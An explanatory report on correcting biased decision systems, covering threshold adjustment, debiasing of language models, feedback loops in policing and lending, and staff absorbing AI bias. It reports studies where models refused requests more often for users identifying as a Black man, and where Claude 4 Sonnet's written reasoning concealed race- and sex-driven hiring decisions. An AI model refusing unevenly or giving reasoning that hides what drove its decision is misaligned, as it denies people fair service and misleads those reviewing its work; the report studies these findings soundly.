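Narla's study includes a monitor that keeps measuring a model's gap after correction. It adds up small excesses over 0.1 and raises an alarm once the total grows too large. The monitor flagged 9 of the 21 corrected models almost at once, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. When Narla simulated drift by returning gaps 60% of the way to their original size, it caught five more. Nobody has yet tested the monitor on drift in a live system.

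Monitoring also needs regular data on outcomes. A lender can compare approval rates every week, but if it defines default over two years, it must wait two years to learn whether this week's decisions satisfied equalized odds. By then it will have judged two more years of applicants. Even when monitoring detects a problem promptly, engineers still have to choose new thresholds and test them again.

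### Random decisions

During checks, Narla noticed that identical runs gave different answers. The tool was choosing between two thresholds at random, as exact equalized odds usually requires, so the same applicant could succeed on one run and fail on the next. Fixing the seed, the starting point for the random numbers, made every decision reproducible for an auditor. But two applicants with the same finances may still get different answers by chance, which neither would accept as a reason.

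Developers may not notice such problems. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* also analyses 4,212 online comments and reports about fairness tools, and finds that users generally lack the expertise to check the results after applying a correction.

An organisation can avoid random decisions by requiring only equal opportunity, but false positive rates may then still differ between groups. A lender would have to decide whether closing that gap justifies refusing some applicants at random.

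### Who changes places

A correction that closes the gap between men and women may also change how the women rank against each other. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, found that several popular methods do this, promoting some members of a group above others for reasons that are hard to explain. They also point out that methods can select very different numbers of people. On one set of income data, one method gave a favourable prediction to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%, while 23.9% actually had high incomes. An employer with 50 vacancies would therefore learn very little from comparing the accuracy of those two methods.

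Setting a separate threshold for each group keeps the ranking of people within each group the same. Suppose biased records make every woman's score 10% lower than it should be. The best-qualified woman still ranks first among women, and multiplying the women's threshold by 0.9 undoes the bias. More generally, Goethals and colleagues prove that if bias has not changed the order within groups, separate thresholds can reproduce the best fair decisions. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) adds that anyone who uses a method that reorders people within a group must give up at least some of the assumptions behind that result.

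Reordering people is sometimes justified. If assessors marked down mothers but not other women, a lower threshold for all women would still leave mothers ranked below equally good women without children. Correcting that requires information about who the assessors treated unfairly, and usually a new model. Without that information, an organisation that reorders people is guessing.

Group totals don't reveal these choices. Laugel (2023), in *When Mitigating Bias is Unfair*, gives an example in which three corrections reach the same accuracy and close the same promotion gap between men and women. One promotes more women and fewer men, another promotes more women, and the third promotes fewer men. In tests, real methods also changed decisions for mostly different people. One mainly affected married, educated people, and another single people. Laugel suggests that auditors ask how many decisions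 changed, whether each group gained or lost, what happened to the overall acceptance rate, and who was affected. Answering these questions takes little computing, since the organisation has both sets of decisions, and would have exposed the 706 misdirected changes in Ontario.

People who lose their place may still object. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) gives an example in which a correction moves only two people down, although other rankings would have met the same group rule. It proposes choosing at random among several acceptable rankings, with the odds set to help whoever would do worst on average. This spreads the burden but again leaves decisions to chance.

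### When output correction is a reasonable choice

Doctors already make a correction of this kind. A common formula overestimates East Asian patients' risk of heart disease, so doctors often use a different threshold when deciding whether to prescribe them statins, according to Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020). The error has a known direction, the formula predicts something doctors care about, and doctors can still consider the individual patient.

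Other organisations need similar conditions. The model should supply scores, not just final decisions, and the outcome it predicts must be a fair measure of what matters. The gap between groups should be large and also appear in new cases, and the groups should be big enough to measure. The organisation also needs accurate group labels, legal permission to use them, and enough staff or money to act on the corrected decisions. Before using the new thresholds, it should count how many people would gain and lose, and plan to measure again after every update.

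An organization that can retrain a model should at least compare retraining with correcting the outputs. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes reweighting the training data as a reasonable first option when some groups are poorly represented in it. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a standard model retrained on local records was more accurate and less biased than the version supplied.

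An organisation may also adjust outputs as a stopgap while it builds a better model, which makes sense if the adjustment takes a day and the new model takes a year. But if the model predicts the wrong target and the vendor won't change it, adjusting thresholds won't fix the problem. Nigam Shah, one of the Stanford researchers whose fairness fixes made clinical predictions less reliable, considers abandoning the model "a perfectly viable option". The organisation would then have to check whether the people who take over the model's decisions are any less biased.

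## Can language models be corrected after training?

A model that predicts loan repayment does one job, so an engineer can compare its scores with actual repayments and adjust the approval threshold. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. One customer may use it to rank job applicants and another to summarise medical notes, and its developer can't foresee every use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore recommends disclosing information about a system's context and supply chain, and testing it under different designs and inputs. It doesn't set a fixed target, such as requiring every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's.

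An employer can still ask a language model to score each résumé from 0 to 100, and could then adjust thresholds as a lender would. But that corrects only one use of the model, with one set of instructions. Rewording the request or adding a paragraph about the company can change the scores and the gap between groups.

### Five kinds of correction

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt, the text a model receives with each request. This doesn't change the model itself. An employer, for example, might add that the law forbids discrimination and that race and sex must not influence the decision.

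Developers can also train the model further on human preferences. People compare pairs of its answers, and engineers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well on the second. If the raters mark down racist answers, the model produces fewer of them. But raters can't mark down a bias they don't notice, and a single answer may not reveal any. In a related method, fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

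A third method edits the model's internal activity. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Engineers run the model on texts about men and texts about women, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction along which the model's activations differ by sex. Suppose texts about men average 6 along that direction and texts about women average 2. The edit sets every reading to the midpoint, 4, and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

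new activation = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v*·*u* is the activation's reading along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. Engineers need group labels for the example texts but not for later applicants, so this method avoids one of the main difficulties with separate thresholds.

Unlearning permanently changes a model by training it to make stereotyped statements less likely. It can overshoot, so that a model that linked nurses with women starts linking them with men. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a method with safeguards against this, and reports that it reduced bias without reversing it or harming the models' general abilities. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that another correction greatly narrowed the gap between "he" and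 "she" in a small model's predictions about nurses and doctors.

Finally, a developer can filter the model's output, either with a separate program that blocks harmful answers or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Filters can catch slurs, but they are little use when a model answers "no" to a job applicant, because nothing in that one word reveals bias.

Models can also refuse some users more often than others. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two models 2,219 prompts on race, gender, religion and politics, and varied only the cues about the user's identity. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were less sanitised. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models too sensitive to explicit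 words about identity. They used one researcher-written instruction for each dialect, so native speakers' own writing might produce different results.

### What early corrections left behind

Researchers were removing directions from word vectors before today's language models existed. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Researchers identified a direction running from "she" to "he" and removed it from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse".

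Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words that leaned most strongly male or female and had a program sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 99.9% of the time before the correction and 92.5% of the time afterwards. With a different method, which built the correction into training, they still matched 85.6% of the time. "Nurse" was no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A résumé program could therefore learn to prefer one cluster over the other without using the gender direction that engineers had removed. Gonen and Goldberg didn't build such a program, so they didn't show that the surviving information would bias a decision.

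Training on human preferences left a similar gap. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed 12 language models thousands of tweets, some in African American English and some in standard American English, and asked, without mentioning race, what the writers were like. In one set, each tweet appeared in both dialects with the same meaning.

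To see what human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained using such feedback. They rated the adjectives each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the question named African Americans, the average rating rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, whose top choices included "brilliant" and "passionate". When only a writer's dialect hinted at their race, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-3.5's top choices for these writers included "lazy" and "aggressive".

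Hofmann and colleagues also had language models decide imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English, so they treated the dialect as a reason to convict. No court would decide a case this way, and the result doesn't show what a model would do with a full case file.

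### Newer models on the same tests

Language models still show prejudice against African American English. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about each. On average, the models judged the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. All 19 models showed a gap in this direction, and it was statistically significant for 14 of them. The gap for professional tone was 77 points, but that question is partly about formality, so the hireability gap is better evidence of prejudice.

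The direction of the bias reversed when Törnberg put different first names into otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names and people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 and 7.6 points respectively. Yet 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg attributes this pattern to developers overcorrecting the bias that auditors most often look for, name discrimination in hiring. That is plausible, but the study tested only the finished models and did not examine how developers had trained them.

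In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between dialects was usually larger when a model saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap grew by 52% on average. Employers who ask a model to choose between applicants are also asking for a side-by-side comparison, which usually produced more bias in the study.

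Kondapally and colleagues then tried to correct a small Llama model by fine-tuning it to give each tweet in African American English the same score it had given the standard English version. When the model rated the two versions separately, the gap between their scores narrowed for half the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it rated them side by side, which it had not been trained to do, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results depended heavily on the instruction's wording and varied from run to run.

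*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts a psychological test of word association. A model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, and must put one of the names beside each word. The score is 1 if Julia gets every wedding word and Ben every office word, 0 if the words are split evenly, and −1 if the stereotype is completely reversed.

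GPT-4 had done very well on ordinary bias tests. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. But in one word-association test, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. The eight models that Bai and colleagues tested showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, although on sexual orientation the bias favoured gay people. GPT-4 also had to recommend one of two candidates, one white and one Black, for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job.

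The test probably overstates prejudice in some cases, because it forces a choice and because words such as "black" and "dark" have negative uses unrelated to people. That wouldn't explain the job recommendations, though. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same split between explicit and implicit stereotypes in later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some models do much better on the test if they reason in writing before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran it on 15 of the stereotypes:

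| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Only the Claude and Gemini rows compare the same model with and without its built-in reasoning setting. OpenAI's row compares two different models, and Llama's uses a prompt to think step by step. Reasoning did not reduce similar associations for words unrelated to social groups, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning interacts with how each developer trained its models.

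### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring

The best test of competing corrections comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

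In the simple version, which earlier studies had used, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap in interview rates rose to between 6 and 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, it rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

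Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning also didn't reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Neither appeared in its reasoning, so an employer checking the explanations for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

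Editing the activations was much more reliable. Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and sex using a separate set of invented scenarios, then applied the edit to real résumés in four downloadable models. The gap fell below 2.5 points in every setting and was usually under 1 point. The edit also worked when the résumés gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly white one, and it carried over from one company's description to another's. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

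This finding is compatible with that of Gonen and Goldberg, who asked whether information about gender remained anywhere in the word vectors. Karvonen and Marks asked only whether it changed a hiring decision, and they accept that an edited model may still associate nursing with women. The decision matters more to an employer. But Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two sexes, left out detailed job descriptions, and didn't try the edit on dialect, where the newer models still do worst. They also cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that removed only about half the bias and carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

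### Small gaps and unstable shortlists

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models without instructing them to avoid bias. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and most models also judged pairs that differed by sex. The table gives the difference in callback rates, in percentage points, for five of the models.

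| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model to favour white names or men. Its racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial phase, but they have only one model from before those changes. They also count the new bias as a failure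 of equal treatment.

These results seem to conflict with GPT-4's tendency to recommend Black candidates for secretarial work, but the studies used different models and different tasks. Gao and colleagues showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a yes or no, while Bai and colleagues required a model to assign two people to two jobs of different status. A model can show no bias on the first task and still be biased on the second.

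The newest evidence on hiring is from November 2026. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 résumés for 11 jobs, then added a name or a line stating the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin. Neither model's scores or rankings changed by a statistically significant amount.

But the models' shortlists varied even when the résumés stayed the same. The researchers scored the unchanged résumés seven times and compared each run's top five with the top five by average score. In a typical run, Luna left out about 30% of the average shortlist, or one or two of the five people, and Sol left out 18%. Adding demographic details changed the shortlists about as much as running the model again, so this variation could hide a small bias. JEV, a cheaper model that returns probabilities without writing text, gave almost the same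 scores each time, so the researchers could detect effects as small as a tenth of a point out of 100. The largest effect was 0.37 points, in favour of candidates who stated an African origin over those who stated a North American one.

An unbiased model is also not necessarily good at choosing staff. On a second set of résumés, already labelled as suitable or unsuitable, Luna would score a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one about 65% of the time, and Sol did no better. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

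*Bias in the Tails* (2026) shows that equal group averages can conceal unequal treatment. In its simulation, models scored the same résumé under eight names, and some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When the models instead scored only the evaluative part of a summary written by another model, no group scored higher overall. But differences of two or more points on a ten-point scale between candidates who differed only in name became three times as common. An auditor comparing group averages would call this an improvement, even though an applicant's score now depended more on their name.

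### Building on someone else's model

Most employers rent a language model from its developer or buy software built on one. Like the college with its dropout software, they control much less than the vendor does. An employer can usually rewrite the prompt, have the model evaluate applicants one at a time, and average several runs to reduce the variation. If it has records of applicants' groups and later performance, it can also adjust the final scores. Editing activations or making the model unlearn a stereotype requires access to the model's internals. In practice, the employer would have to use a downloadable model or persuade the developer to make the change. Karvonen and Marks found bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could test their edit only on downloadable models.

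A company could also hide names, but a person's college or way of writing can reveal much the same information. It could have a model translate everything into standard English before scoring it, but the translation could introduce errors. Haq and Saldías cite work by Deas and colleagues in which language models often distorted the sentiment of texts in African American English.

Some customers fine-tune a model on their own records, which can undo earlier corrections for bias. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social bias, and proposes a training method that limits the effect. It studied BERT models, which are far smaller than the models that now screen résumés, so the size of the risk in current systems is uncertain. Still, a model fine-tuned on biased staff ratings can learn their bias. More encouragingly, *Mitigating Biases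 in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* found that a correction made to one version of a model also worked on other versions, but it concluded that stereotypes from the initial training persist through fine-tuning.

Developers publish some test results in documents called system cards, but these may not cover a customer's use. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform much like its earlier models on bias and integrity. On that subject, the card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers political even-handedness, election integrity and a question-answering benchmark for bias. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 steered Black candidates towards secretarial work even though it had almost perfect results on part of that benchmark. An employer would learn more by testing its own prompt and job descriptions on pairs of résumés that differ only in name, college or dialect.

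An employer that tests a model for bias would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, as Ul Haq and colleagues advise. In under three years, the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested went from favouring white names to favouring Black names to favouring neither. An employer that had corrected for the first bias and kept the same adjustment would have made the second bias worse.

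## Does the harm stop when the system is corrected?

An employer that removes the bias from its screening model still has the records the old version produced and the staff who worked with it. The people it wrongly rejected may be worse off when they next apply, and other organisations may have copies of the old results. Most of the evidence on how long such effects last comes from mathematical models, simulations and short experiments, and much less comes from organisations that corrected a system and then checked what happened.

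### Records that reproduce the bias

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. The patrols record the crimes they find, and the software uses those records for its next predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

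Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled North more heavily in the past, so it accounts for 60 of the 100 crimes on record. The software assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, so it sends 60 of each month's 100 patrols to North and 40 to South. If one patrol in five finds a crime, the police add 12 crimes to North's record and 8 to South's in the first month. North then has 72 of 120 recorded crimes, which is still 60%. After a year it will have about 204 of 340. The record will have more than tripled in size, but it will still overstate North's share of crime by the same amount.

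If the city now buys better software and trains it on the same records, the new model will also predict that North has 60% of the crime. To discover that the districts are equal, someone has to divide each district's new crimes by the number of patrols sent there. North had 144 new crimes from 720 patrols and South had 96 from 480, so both had one new crime for every five patrols. A city that kept no log of its patrols can't make this calculation.

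The error grows when the districts' true crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 30% of the time in North and 20% of the time in South, so that North has 60% of the crime. The record starts with ten crimes in each district, and the table shows the average result.

| Month | Patrols, North | Patrols, South | Crimes found, North | Crimes found, South | North's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
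| 1 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 56% |
| 2 | 56 | 44 | 17 | 9 | 59% |
| 3 | 59 | 41 | 18 | 8 | 62% |
| 4 | 62 | 38 | 18 | 8 | 63% |
| 10 | 69 | 31 | 21 | 6 | 70% |

The software seems to become more accurate until month 4, when North's share of patrols passes the 60% that its crime would justify and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the two districts' crime rates are 11% and 10%.

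Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the police go, so including them reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. A simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, divided patrols between the two districts with the most recorded incidents. The top district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the model eventually sent all of them there when it used only crimes that officers found. The error was smaller when residents' reports had equal weight.

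Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by ignoring a larger share of the crimes found in a district the more often police go there. If 62% of patrols go to North, the police leave 62% of the crimes they find there out of the training data, and 38% of those they find in South. In month 4 of the example, this keeps an average of 7.1 crimes from North and 4.7 from South, a ratio of 60 to 40. A city can do this without access to the software's internals, because it only filters the data going in. When the researchers tried it on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing tool, the predictions hovered around the right ratio but were still noisy.

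The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that residents report it at its true rate. The researchers call this one of their most crucial assumptions and accept that their solution might not work without it. If officers search more people in North than in South for the same behaviour, each patrol there will find more crime, and adjusting for the number of patrols will not remove that bias.

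Random exploration is another way to get better data. The police could choose some patrol locations at random and train the software only on what those patrols find. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, then see who repays. Some would default, but the results would provide information that the old records can't. Other institutions can't experiment so freely. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of deciding bail by coin toss.

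There is less evidence from real police forces. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation of predictive policing in the United States by The Markup, a news organisation, which found that the software often predicted many times more crime in other neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones. This disparity is serious, but the finding doesn't show how much of it came from earlier patrols directed by the software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that simulated patrols in Baltimore became less evenly spread over about a year. The mathematics of the feedback loop is sound, but the size of the effect in any working police force is still unknown.

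### Borrowers whose scores have changed

A lender can retrain its model on good data and still refuse people because of the old model's effects on them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how a loan changes a borrower's later credit score. It uses the same American credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, and assumes that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150.

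Suppose two women both have a credit score of 600, and both would repay a loan. A biased model lends to the first and refuses the second. The first woman repays and her score rises to 675, while the second's stays at 600. The lender then adopts a corrected model that approves everyone above 650, whatever their group, so it approves the first woman and refuses the second. An auditor would correctly find that the new model treats equal scores equally, but the two women's scores differ only because of the old model.

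Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether fairness rules help the groups they are meant to help. By their figures, a loan raises a borrower's score on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance of at least 80% to break even. Borrowers between those two points would gain on average from loans that the lender doesn't want to make. If a fairness rule makes it lend to people with a 75% chance of repaying, their scores rise by about 19 points on average, but if the rule also makes it lend to people with a 50% chance, those people's scores fall by about 38 points on average.

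Demographic parity, which required the lender to approve Black and white applicants at the same rate, lowered Black borrowers' average score in one of the two simulations. In that simulation, the lender lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. White people made up 82% of the simulated population, so it was cheaper for the lender to make bad loans to the smaller group than to refuse many profitable white customers. When losses were ten times profits, the lender was more cautious with everyone, and demographic parity no longer lowered Black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity didn't lower it in either simulation.

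This is a good argument against choosing a fairness rule without asking what happens to the people approved under it, but a weaker one against correcting a biased model. Liu and colleagues also show that fairness rules are more likely to help a group when the lender underestimates its repayment, because the lender was already making that group too few loans.

In the model, a refused applicant's score stays where it was, so the only harm to her is a widening gap between her and the people who got loans. Because a real applicant may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate and fall behind, the model probably understates the harm of a wrongful refusal. The researchers note that it could be extended to include such effects.

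Valdrighi and colleagues use a similar model to ask whether fairness looks too expensive when a lender judges it only on past data. A lender comparing policies before launch usually finds that the fairer ones cost more. But if loans improve the finances of people in the disadvantaged group, they return as better customers, and the researchers prove that a fairer policy can then be better for both the lender and the group. A rule that helps the worse-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate achieves this if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would. A rule that equalises the groups may also cut approvals in the better-off group, so the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group has to exceed its loss on the better-off one.

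They also found that a lender's results can improve because borrowers are doing worse. If the lender counts only its mistakes, it does well when applicants are almost certain to default, because it can refuse them all and nearly always be right. Better accuracy after a correction therefore doesn't show that applicants are better off.

Both papers rely on assumptions about how loans change scores, and neither followed real borrowers. The basic mechanism is hard to doubt, because lenders use repayment history, but nobody can tell from these models how much a wrongful refusal lowers a score or for how long. Fresh training data will not undo the damage to the second woman's score, since 600 is accurate. The lender would have to rerun the applications it refused through the corrected model and offer loans to the people it should have approved.

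### Staff who learned from the model

When Amsterdam stopped its welfare pilot, applications went back to the caseworkers. Returning decisions to people may not end the harm if they have worked with a biased system for years, because they may have learned to decide as it did.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented medical task. Participants looked at squares filled with dark and light cells and decided whether each "tissue sample" showed a disease, according to which colour was more common. Half of them also saw a recommendation from a supposed AI. The AI was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of colours.

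In the second of three experiments, with 199 people, those who used the AI misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the people who had used it still misclassified 18% of these samples, compared with 5% in the other group. In the third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only slightly, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it.

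The bias also spread to samples the AI had never judged. Some had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so there was no right answer, and people who had used the AI tended to classify them in the direction of its errors. The effect size, *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals, was 0.37 in the second experiment and 0.61 in the third. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. About 81% of participants in the third experiment had spotted mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing the problem didn't reliably protect people.

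Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how bias passes from people to an AI and back to people, with 1,401 participants across their experiments. Fifty people first judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although the right figure was 50%. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and said "more sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people then did the task while seeing the AI's answers. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's view of each set rose from 49.9% "more sad" to 56.3% on average (*d* = 0.84), and reached 61% by the end. People who instead saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

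A further experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures it generated of a financial manager. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these pictures, and chose again. The share choosing a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect size for the difference between groups was 0.46.

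A welfare office or employer that deletes a biased model and its scores could still bring the bias back by training its next model on staff decisions that the old one influenced. Smart Check was trained on past investigators' judgments, although nobody has shown that an earlier model had influenced them.

The participants were students and online volunteers, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to experienced staff. Expertise may not offer much protection, though. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), an online experiment with 290 people, found that people accepted weaker evidence when a system recommended answers than when it was designed to help them test hypotheses, and that experts were as susceptible as novices. It is also unclear whether the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute tested participants without the AI in the same session, and Glickman and Sharot say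 that further research is needed on this question.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, repeated the tissue task in three new experiments with 616 people. Telling participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced the bias they picked up more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but warned participants still made more mistakes than people who had never had the AI's help. These experiments support the original finding, though they come from the same researchers using the same task. The closest thing to field evidence is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which the new paper cites, but it is very limited because it covers only one group of clinicians. It reported that they had unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's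 predictions.

All the warnings came before people used the AI, so they don't show how to retrain staff who have already absorbed its errors. Working with a better system may partly retrain them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what share of dots was moving to the right, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that people's use of gender stereotypes shifted with the direction of a simulated AI's bias, but it measured this while the AI was still influencing them. An organisation that corrects a system could give its staff old cases with known right answers, including the kinds the system got wrong, and check whether they still make its mistakes.

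### Flags in other agencies' files

Organisations also pass results on to each other. The Dutch tax authority, for example, shared its list of suspected fraudsters with other public bodies. Suppose a welfare agency's model wrongly flags a family, and the agency sends the flag to a housing office. The housing officer sees the words "suspected fraud", but not the score behind them or the version of the model that produced it. When the welfare agency corrects its model, the flag stays in the housing office's files. If the housing office trains its own model on those files, the error enters a system that the welfare agency's engineers have never seen.

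To stop this, the agency has to tell everyone who received the flag to delete it and ask them to review any decision that relied on it. It can do this only if it logged what it sent and to whom. The evidence for this kind of spread comes from individual cases, so it is hard to say how common it is. But the mechanism is clear without psychological theory or simulation, because a copied file doesn't change when someone edits the original.

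### One vendor, many employers

An applicant can also meet the same bias repeatedly without anyone sharing a file, because many employers buy screening software from the same company. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, whose job applications were rejected over and over. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

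Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not normally a moral concern in itself. Someone turned down by one employer for a silly reason can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, one arbitrary judgment can shut a person out of many opportunities. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this kind of result outcome homogenization. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms can also make worse decisions overall when many of them adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any single firm.

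For years, only a few stories supported this theory. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants, and employers typically rejected those people without looking further.

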